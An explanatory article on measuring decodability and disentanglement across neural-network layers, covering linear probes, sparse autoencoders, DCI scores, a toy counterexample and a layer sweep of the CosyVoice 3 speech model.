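# Decodability and Disentanglement Across the Layers of a Neural Network

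## What does it mean to read a property from a layer, and what does it mean for the property to be separated?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. Researchers who study a network's internals want to know what information those numbers contain, such as whether a text is in French, whether a voice is laughing, or which country a city belongs to. A human-recognisable fact of this kind is a *property*. A property is *decodable* at a layer if a simple classifier can predict it from that layer's numbers. It is *disentangled* there if only a few of those numbers encode it and those few encode little else. A property can be decodable at a layer without being disentangled, and researchers choosing a layer often measure only decodability.

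### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. That vector begins the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself: it expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. Both parts add their output to the stream:

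stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the field, gives the stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling steps.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a residual-stream activation has 512 numbers.

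Because each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer writes can still be there many layers later. A property may therefore be easy to read at a layer that did nothing to produce it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes this point about probe accuracy.

### Reading a property with a linear probe

Researchers usually read a property from a layer with a *linear probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up. The researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network with frozen weights and saves the activations at one layer. A separate, small classifier then learns to predict the labels from those activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and the constant. The probe's accuracy on examples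 kept out of its training measures the property's decodability at that layer.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for French. They ran passages in many languages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament documents, through seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each passage, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a classifier to predict from the average whether the passage was French. They also limited how many coordinates the classifier could use, whereas an ordinary, or dense, probe may use them all. As they point out, a signal for French nouns alone would raise the average in French passages just as a signal for French in general would, so they also recorded the activation at every token to rule that out.

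A good score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer. The network may still not use that information, because the probe's training has no connection with the network's task, as Belinkov stresses. A bad score doesn't prove the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Researchers mostly accept that limit because a more powerful classifier might work out the property itself, and its success would then reflect the classifier's abilities rather than the layer's contents.

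### Neurons that carry several properties

A dense probe can spread its weights over the whole activation, so a high score doesn't show how the layer stores the property. In the simplest arrangement, each property would have its own neuron, which is one number in the MLP's longer inner list. A neuron that responds to one property is *monosemantic*, and one that responds to several unrelated properties is *polysemantic*. Gurnee and colleagues found good candidates for monosemantic neurons and clear cases of polysemantic ones.

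Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 70-million-parameter model that was active on French tokens and nearly inactive on others. When they held its activation at zero, the model's prediction loss rose by an average of 8% on French passages and barely changed on other text. But the neuron also fired on French names within passages in other languages. The researchers say it is extremely difficult to prove that any neuron is monosemantic, because a rare second trigger can go unnoticed in a corpus of billions of tokens.

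The results for compound words were different. The researchers looked for neurons that fire on "social security" but not when either word is paired with another, and did the same for 20 other compounds. In the test data, many single neurons distinguished their compound almost perfectly, but on a much wider body of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three fired on few of the same phrases apart from that one.

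The leading explanation for such sharing is *superposition*, the storage of more properties than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in a tiny network that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because when directions overlap, one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. This matters little if features rarely occur together. Interference is also less of a problem in larger spaces,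 because although a space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as dimensions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of it, and they cite work in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

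There is a further reason not to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to carry a single property. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you mixed all the coordinates of a vector with an invertible matrix and undid the mixing in the weights that come next, the network would behave exactly as before, even though the coordinates would be completely different. A linear probe could adjust its own weights to compensate, so properties would remain decodable, but a coordinate that had carried one property could easily stop doing so. MLP neurons are less arbitrary because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. This makes properties somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, which is why Gurnee and colleagues probed there.

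### How a sparse autoencoder works

If properties lie along directions rather than coordinates, a researcher can try to find those directions and treat them as the units. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much smaller network used to find them. It learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which may be active at a time.

Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. An activation x enters the *encoder*, which computes

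c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of c are the *latents*. There are more of them than there are numbers in x: with a dictionary of twice the size, a 512-number activation yields 1,024 latents, most of them zero for any given token. Each latent has a direction of its own in the original space. The *decoder* multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

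‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them towards zero, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Cunningham and colleagues fix every dictionary direction at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the latents and lengthening the directions to match, without setting any latent to zero.

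Sparse autoencoders have many variants. Cunningham and colleagues use the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, transposing it for one of them, while others, such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), learn a separate matrix for each. Top-k autoencoders, which Barez and colleagues also describe, replace the penalty with a fixed rule that keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

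A probe for French learns from examples marked as French, but an autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns only to rebuild activations using a few latents at a time, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. The hope that latents will be monosemantic depends on the superposition picture. If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, then the dictionary that needs the fewest latents to rebuild it should consist of those same directions.

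For example, Cunningham and colleagues show a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, while the residual-stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes is polysemantic. But this latent does not fire on all apostrophes. A second latent fires on those in words like "they'll", and a third on those in words like "don't". A latent can therefore be specific and still cover only part of the property a researcher has in mind.

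The same paper has an early sign that depth matters. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict its activity on new texts from the description. In the early layers, latents scored far better than coordinates or the directions from older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoders do worse in late layers or whether late latents are harder to describe from the input text, since many may make sense only through their effect on the output.

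### The two conditions side by side

A probe may combine every coordinate of a layer to predict a property. Disentanglement depends on whether a few units are enough to predict the property, and whether those units also encode anything else.

A *unit* here is a single neuron or a single latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example of a property that could be read from a layer but was not found in any single unit. A linear probe using all 256 coordinates of the physics model's representation predicted the error in an estimated direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. No single latent of the autoencoder passed the researchers' checks for the same property. Some of the difference arises because the probe had labels and the autoencoder did not, so this result alone does not show that the layer is tangled.

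Separation is also a matter of degree, since a property may be readable from ten latents but not from one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a study of how well interpretability methods separate known concepts in language models, probes on about ten latents recovered most of the performance of a probe on the entire residual vector.

Whether the units carry anything else needs a separate check. The "social security" neurons would easily pass a test of whether a few units suffice to read the property, even though each one fires on many unrelated phrases.

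### Where the layer question came from

According to Belinkov, the first probing studies appeared in 2015 and examined word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words and have no layers to compare. The practice of comparing layers comes mostly from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They placed probes at many points in image classifiers and likened them to thermometers, because the probes took readings without disturbing the network. Each probe had to predict the image's class, the same label the network had learned to output.

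In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once along the way, from 0.76 to 0.77. The error also fell smoothly with depth in Inception v3, another large classifier, and in a small network for handwritten digits, which had one minor kink.

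This is possible even though a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio argue that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. They show a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time. Layers discard information and leave the rest in a more usable form.

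Their explanation for the steady rise applies only to the label that the network outputs. A classifier of this sort ends in a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This gives no reason to expect the same curve for an accent or a verb tense, which the network may need halfway through and not at the end. In language models, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that linear probes tend to do best at intermediate layers, and it lists the reason among the field's open problems. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites probes for place and time that instead improve through the early layers and then level off around the middle of the network.

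The main legacy of the 2016 work is the *layer sweep*, in which a researcher trains a probe at every layer, compares the scores and continues with the best layer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies whether activations reveal errors that a model's stated confidence misses, uses the layer with the highest average probe score for all later stages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sweeps 32 layers and uses the earliest of those with the top score for detection, but it selects the layers for changing the model's behaviour separately. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses a different criterion because, as explained earlier, a late layer may only be passing a property along. It chooses the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is within a few percentage points of the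 peak.

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy makes sense if the probe itself will be used as the detector. It is harder to justify if the next step is to look for a neuron that represents the property, or to train a sparse autoencoder in the hope of finding a clean latent, because probe accuracy does not measure how many coordinates the probe needed or what else those coordinates carry. Does the layer where a probe scores best also hold the property in the fewest and cleanest units?

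## How are the two scored, and can they rank layers differently?

The layer where a probe scores best need not be the layer with the cleanest units. An example with only two numbers per layer can prove this. The proof depends on distinguishing how much information about a property a layer contains, how much of that information a linear probe can read, and how much of it a few units hold.

### Information that is present and information a probe can read

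Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measure the information present with mutual information. For a property T and a representation R it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. A yes-or-no property that is true half the time has an uncertainty of one bit, so a layer can hold at most one bit about it.

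Each layer computes its activations from the layer before. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, says that a chain of this kind can lose information about T but never add any:

I(T; layer ℓ+1) ≤ I(T; layer ℓ) ≤ I(T; input)

The inequality applies to the layer as a whole. In a transformer, attention can add information to the vector at one token position, but only information that the layer below already contained at other positions.

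Language models may not lose any information either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only models, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. They proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position if the model's components are smooth functions and its starting weights are random. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts that produced the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the vectors of a single layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matches. Every layer of such a model therefore holds everything the text reveals about a property, so mutual information cannot rank the layers. Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about BERT, an earlier language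 model, and argued that researchers needed a formal definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

Information can become easier to extract with depth. Suppose a layer holds two independent yes-or-no properties, a and b, each as a 0 or a 1. The layer contains full information about whether a and b differ, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer computes a number that is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can get all four right, although the amount of information about whether they differ has not changed.

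Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a formula. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the smallest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is the information a linear probe can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is nearly useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it raises the usable information from almost nothing. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist*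 (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The two agree on the substance, since the inequality limits mutual information, not usable information.

In recent models, linear decodability can rise or fall with depth. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that in models that feed images or sound into a transformer without a separate encoder, concepts became easier for a linear probe to read in deeper layers. In Chameleon, which converts images into discrete tokens, probe accuracy started low, peaked at layer 8 and then declined. In text models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the identity of the input token was hardest to read around the middle of the network, became partly readable again later, and then became less readable near the end. Since layers cannot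 create information, whatever became readable in the later layers must have been in the middle layers too, in a form or at a position that the probe could not use.

A decodability score is therefore specific to a layer and a type of probe. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) include both in their definition, along with the amount of error the researcher will tolerate. They add that a failed probe may mean only that the experiment was too small. When they tried to decode a drone's speed towards or away from the camera from video representations, the best correlation was 0.08, but their data could reliably reveal only correlations of about 0.6 or more.

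### Scoring a probe

*Accuracy* is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the mix of examples and on the cut-off between yes and no. If nine passages in ten are not French, a probe that labels every passage "not French" is 90% accurate.

*ROC-AUC* avoids both problems by using the probe's raw score s. It compares a random positive example with a random negative one:

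ROC-AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Gurnee and colleagues mainly used a third score, F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the probe's yes answers that are right) with *recall* (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are informative separately when the probe uses only a few neurons. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons also fire for other things or represent something broader than the property. High precision with low recall suggests that they represent something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

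### Scoring a handful of units

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. Plotting its score against k shows how many units it takes to decode the property. Choosing the units is the hard part, since there are about 22 million ways to pick three units out of 512.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts for choosing neurons. Some rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, by their mutual information with the label, or by the size of their weights in a dense probe. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. For small k, they could also use an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best subset of the neurons that pass a first filter. After choosing neurons by any of these methods, they trained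 a new probe on those neurons alone.

With k equal to 1, this becomes the *top-1 test*. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to the latents of a speech generator. At each layer they trained a linear probe on all 16,384 latents five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data, and averaged the weights. They then took the latent with the largest average weight, ignoring its sign, retrained the probe on that latent alone, and reported the ROC-AUC. They repeated this with the top 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 latents.

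The test can underestimate how well a single latent encodes the property, because the latent with the largest weight in a dense probe is not always the best one on its own. Koriagin and colleagues call this a monosemanticity test, but it covers only half of disentanglement because it does not check what else the latent responds to.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score the two halves separately. Their framework needs labels for several properties at once. A researcher trains one predictor per property and records how much each unit contributes to each prediction in a table, where R_ij is the importance of unit i for property j. With a linear predictor, R_ij is the absolute value of the unit's weight, after rescaling all units and properties to the same mean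 and variance. The linear predictor is a *lasso* regression, which penalises large weights and so pushes unneeded ones to zero.

The disentanglement score asks whether a unit matters for one property or for many. Dividing each unit's importances by their sum gives shares P_ij. With K properties, the score of unit i is one minus the entropy of its shares:

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

A unit scores 1 if it matters for only one property and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two properties, a unit with 80% of its importance on one of them scores only 0.28. The overall score D is an average over units, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so unused units hardly count.

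Completeness asks the opposite question, whether a property depends on one unit or on many. This time the importances for each *property* are divided by their sum, giving shares Q_ij. With L units,

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij

and the overall score C is the plain average over properties. Informativeness is simply how well the predictors do. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, so that lower is better. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, an extension of the framework, subtract the error from 1 so that higher is better.

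In the general sense, disentanglement means that a factor is encoded in few units and that those units carry little else. The disentanglement score, D, measures only whether the units carry little else, while C measures whether they are few. The top-1 test is closer to C. Informativeness measures decodability when the predictor is linear, and it comes close to measuring the information present when the predictor is very powerful.

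D also covers only the properties that the researcher has labelled. The neurons that fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases could score close to 1 if none of those other phrases were labelled. With only one labelled property, D is undefined, because a logarithm cannot have base 1.

### Two layers that the scores rank in opposite order

Suppose two properties, *a* and *b*, are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Layer A holds the two numbers *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Layer B holds an exact copy of *b* and a copy of *a* with 5% of its values flipped.

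On layer A, a dense probe for a can add the two units and halve the result, since (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, so its accuracy is 1.00. On layer B, it can do no better than use the first unit, which is right 95% of the time. The second unit doesn't help because b is independent of a.

Single units give the opposite result. On layer A, the unit a + b equals 1 or 2 when a is 1, and 0 or 1 when a is 0. A random positive and a random negative therefore form one of four equally likely pairs. The positive is higher in three and ties in the fourth, so the ROC-AUC is (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. The unit a − b has the same ROC-AUC. On layer B, the first unit alone has a ROC-AUC of 0.95.

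For the disentanglement and completeness scores, the predictors on layer A are

a = ½(a + b) + ½(a − b)

b = ½(a + b) − ½(a − b)

All four weights have the same absolute value. Each unit therefore matters equally for both properties, and each property depends equally on both units, so D and C are both 0. On layer B, the predictor for a uses only the first unit and the predictor for b uses only the second, so D and C are both 1.

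| Score | Layer A: a + b, a − b | Layer B: a with 5% flipped, b |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| Dense probe for a, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dense probe for a, ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Best single unit for a, ROC-AUC | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Disentanglement score D | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness score C | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who picks the layer with the best probe would choose A, but find no unit there that stands for a. The order stays reversed at any flip rate above zero and below 12.5%, not just at 5%, because the single-unit ROC-AUC on layer B is one minus the flip rate. With no flips, the dense probes would tie at 1.00, and only the unit-level scores would distinguish the layers. Such ties matter in practice because probes often reach their maximum score at many layers.

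Eastwood and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison with photographs of a robot arm, labelled with seven properties, including the object's colour and the camera's height. One artificial code consisted of the seven labels plus a little noise. The other mixed the labels so that every unit contained some of each. With small neural networks as predictors, the noisy labels scored 0.97 on both D and C and 0.89 on informativeness. The mixed labels scored a perfect 1.0 on informativeness, but 0.13 on D and 0.22 on C.

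The same disagreement can arise in codes that a network has learned. Eastwood and Williams trained several image models on computer-drawn teapots that varied in orientation and colour. With random forests, a flexible nonlinear method, as the predictors, a model called InfoGAN beat a variational autoencoder on D (0.91 against 0.86) and on C (0.87 against 0.75), but predictions from the autoencoder's code had less error (0.09 against 0.13). With linear predictors, InfoGAN was ahead on all three scores, so the disagreement depended on the predictor. Both experiments compared whole codes rather than the layers of one network, so they show that the scores can disagree but not how often they do so across layers.

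D and C also have weaknesses. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested D on artificial codes whose structure they had chosen. When properties are correlated, as an accent and a speaker's home town would be, D can fall even if the code is disentangled, because the predictor spreads its weights over related units. Extra units can raise D. For a code that mixed its properties linearly, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per property to about 0.80 with ten. An autoencoder with thousands of latents, scored on a handful of labelled properties, has far more than ten units per property.

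Researchers nevertheless apply these scores to sparse autoencoders. *From Isolation to Entanglement* computes them with learned features as the units and known concepts as the properties. Saget, Dugué and colleagues recommend a version based on mutual information for autoencoders trained on speakers' voices, because it agreed with a separate, task-based measure of interpretability (*Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, 2026).

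### Units and directions

The two units in layer A hold (a + b, a − b), which is the clean pair (a, b) rotated by 45 degrees and stretched by a factor of about 1.4, with the sign of one coordinate flipped. Each unit mixes the two properties equally, but a and b still have separate directions in the layer, at right angles to each other. A researcher could therefore erase a by removing its direction and leave b untouched.

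The two scores differ in how much a code may be transformed to match the true properties. Joshi and colleagues distinguish codes that match these properties after their units are reordered and rescaled from codes that match only after a general linear mixing. A linear probe can undo any such mixing, so its score does not distinguish the two kinds. D and C can distinguish them only because they depend on the coordinates. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that if the data do not determine a code's rotation, informativeness is still a valid measure but D and C are not.

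Some properties do not fit into a single unit in any coordinates. Lee and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. A circle needs two dimensions, so its completeness score stays below 1 even if those dimensions carry nothing else. For such properties, it makes more sense to ask whether each has its own *subspace*, a small set of directions.

Nearly perpendicular weights in two probes are weak evidence that the network represents the two properties separately. Lee and colleagues point to findings that even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in spaces with many dimensions. An intervention that changes one property and leaves the other alone is stronger evidence.

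### Why the residual stream needs a dictionary

The choice of coordinates is a particular problem in the residual stream. One could mix its coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. A top-1 test on raw coordinates could therefore give different scores to two models that behave identically. In practice, the coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. However, a coordinate that stands out does not necessarily represent a single property.

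A sparse autoencoder provides units that do not depend on how the stream is rotated. Its training objective contains only the size of the latents and the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, which rotation does not change. If the whole stream were rotated, rotating the dictionary's directions to match would give the same loss and leave every latent's value unchanged on every input. The top-1 test and the D and C scores can therefore be applied to a definite set of units.

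Those units depend on the autoencoder's objective as well as the layer. On layer A, a dictionary with two latents could recover a and b exactly. A dictionary with three latents, one for a without b, one for b without a, and one for both together, reconstructs the layer just as well and has a lower penalty on total activity. But its best single latent for a fires on only half of the positive examples and has a ROC-AUC of 0.75, below the 0.875 of the raw coordinates.

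## What did a layer sweep of a text-to-speech model find?

Koriagin and colleagues measured both conditions at seven layers of CosyVoice 3, a text-to-speech model. From layer 8 onwards, a linear probe on the whole layer detected laughter, emotion and accent almost perfectly. A single latent did best in the middle of the network. For laughter, the single-latent ROC-AUC fell from 0.929 at layer 16 to 0.695 at layer 20, while the whole-layer probe stayed at 1.000. The laughing and neutral clips came from different collections of recordings, so these scores may reflect differences between the collections rather than laughter.

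### The model and its dictionaries

CosyVoice 3 imitates a voice from a short recording, called the speech prompt. As Du, Gao and colleagues explain in *CosyVoice 3* (2025), a tokenizer first converts the recording into discrete speech tokens, 25 per second, or one every 40 milliseconds. A language model takes the text and the prompt's speech tokens and generates new speech tokens one at a time. Other networks then turn the new tokens into a sound wave.

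Koriagin and colleagues studied only the language model, a version of the small text model Qwen2.5-0.5B with 896 numbers in its residual stream. They give its depth as 28 layers in one place and 24 in another. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 24 layers for this model and 28 for the next size up, and the sweep's layer numbers, 0 to 23, also fit 24. They call layer 0 the embedding output, meaning the vectors before any attention or MLP has acted, and layer 23 the final hidden state. One of these descriptions is off by one, because if layer 0 is the embedding output, the final state of a 24-layer network is layer 24.

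They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each layer they studied, on about 250 million tokens from Emilia, a large collection of everyday speech. Each autoencoder has 16,384 latents, about 18 for every coordinate of the stream. The autoencoders use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, here at 50.

### How the probes worked

For each property, Koriagin and colleagues played the model recordings that had the property and recordings that did not. The negative examples were always the same 500 clips of neutral speech from Emilia, between 2 and 20 seconds long. The positive examples came from three other datasets:

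| Property | Positive examples | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 500 laughter clips from VocalSound | 1 |
| Emotion | 500 clips per emotion from ESD, an emotional speech database | 4: happy, sad, angry, surprised |
| Accent | Recordings from VCTK, grouped by the speaker's accent | 11, from Scottish to South African |

The text accompanying the recordings came from one shared pool of 500 short sentences, so the answer could not be inferred from the wording.

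Each probe used one activation per recording, taken at the last speech token of the prompt. Attention can carry information to this position from earlier in the clip. Koriagin and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the 896 coordinates of the stream and, separately, on the latents. Each ROC-AUC score is an average over five held-out fifths of the data. The top-1 test, as before, retrains the latent probe on only its most heavily weighted latent.

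### A plateau and a hump

These are the ROC-AUC scores of the probes that could use a whole layer, with emotion and accent averaged over their separate probes:

| Layer | Laughter, coordinates | Laughter, latents | Emotion, coordinates | Accent, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
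| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 23 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All three properties pass 0.99 by layer 8 and then stay at or near the maximum, so no single layer of this model is best for decodability. Scores are already high at layer 0. Du, Gao and colleagues trained the tokenizer partly on recognising emotions and sound events, so the speech tokens may carry much of this information before the language model processes them.

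The scores for a single latent behave differently:

| Layer | Laughter, top-1 | Emotion, top-1 | Accent, top-1 | Laughter gap (coordinates minus top-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.762 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.925 | 0.091 |
| 12 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.923 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.835 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.695 | 0.887 | 0.789 | 0.305 |
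| 23 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.836 | 0.169 |

At layer 0, the chosen latent is barely better than guessing for emotion, accent or laughter. It scores highest for emotion at layers 12 and 16, and for accent at layers 8 and 12. For laughter, the gap between the whole-layer probe and the chosen latent shrinks from 0.377 at layer 0 to 0.071 at layer 16, then widens to 0.305 at layer 20. The whole-layer probe is at its ceiling from layer 8 onwards, so all later changes in the gap come from the latent.

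A probe on all the dictionary's latents still scores 1.000 at layer 20, so the dictionary encodes the laughter there. The chosen latent holds only part of that information.

A little arithmetic shows how large that part might be. Suppose a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share p of the laughing clips and a share q of the neutral ones. A random laughing clip outranks a random neutral one with probability p(1 − q), and ties count half, which gives

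ROC-AUC = ½(1 + p − q)

A latent that never fired on neutral clips would score 0.929 if it fired on 86% of the laughing clips, and 0.695 if it fired on only 39% of them. The low score at layer 20 could therefore come from a latent that responds only to laughter but misses most of it, or equally from one that fires on 70% of the laughing clips and 31% of the neutral ones.

### What kinds of latents the layers contain

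Koriagin and colleagues also sorted the latents by the tokens that activate them. For each latent, they found the 20 positions in the data where it was most active. They called it an audio latent if at least 80% of those positions were speech tokens, a text latent if at most 20% were, and a mixed latent otherwise.

At layer 0, 45.1% of the latents were audio, 42.6% mixed and 12.3% text. The mixed share was highest at layer 12, at 47.3%, and fell to 4.1% by layer 20. Audio latents made up 76.1% at layer 16 and 74.3% at layer 20, but at layer 23, 83.1% were text latents. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine text and sound, that layers 16 to 20 determine the sound to be produced, and that the last layer moves back towards a space aligned with the text vocabulary. The claim about the last layer is the weakest because, as they note, their sequences at layer 23 were much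 shorter than at the other layers and skewed heavily towards text positions, which would by itself produce more text latents.

This shift alone does not explain laughter's top-1 scores. Audio latents are common where laughter's score is highest, but the score differs by 0.234 between layers 16 and 20, which have nearly the same share of audio latents.

Laughter's top-1 score drops at layer 20, where the autoencoder reconstructs activations least well, so some of the drop may be due to the autoencoder rather than the layer. *Explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces, was between 0.97 and 0.99 in layers 0 to 8, fell to its lowest value of 0.82 at layer 20, and recovered to 0.945 at layer 23. At layer 20, it was 0.080 lower for speech positions than for text positions. Reconstruction quality alone cannot explain the top-1 scores, though,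 because it was excellent at layer 0, where no property had a useful top-1 latent.

### Why could one latent produce laughter at layer 20?

Koriagin and colleagues steered the model at layer 20, and it worked even though laughter's top-1 score is lower there than at any other layer after the first. At each speech token, they encoded the activation with the autoencoder, added a strength α multiplied by a latent-specific activation scale to one latent, decoded the result, and replaced the original activation in the stream with it. They tried this with 40 voices and 10 texts and scored the resulting speech with separate classifiers and measurements.

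| Latent | Measurement | Baseline | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14834, laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 at α = 60 |
| 11402, gender cues | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 at α = −50, 0.063 at α = 50 |
| 3024, speech rate | Seconds of voiced sound | 3.96 | 10.57 at α = −50, 2.75 at α = 50 |

Several things could explain why a layer with such a poor single-latent score contains a latent that makes the model produce laughter, and more than one of them could be true.

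One possible explanation is that the top-1 test used the wrong latent. The probe had 16,384 inputs and only about 800 training clips, so many sets of weights would have fitted the training data equally well, and the largest weight in any one set need not belong to the best latent. Because the rule ignores the sign of the weight, the chosen latent may even have been one for ordinary speech, whose inactivity during laughter is useful to the probe. Koriagin and colleagues do not say which latent was chosen at layer 20, so it is unclear whether it was 14834.

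Another possible answer is that laughter is split across several latents. Koriagin and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label latents from the examples that activated them most. At layer 20, it labeled a second latent, number 233, "The sound of human laughter". If 233 and 14834 respond to different laughs, or to different moments of a laugh, neither alone would detect every clip that contains laughter, but either might still make the model produce laughter.

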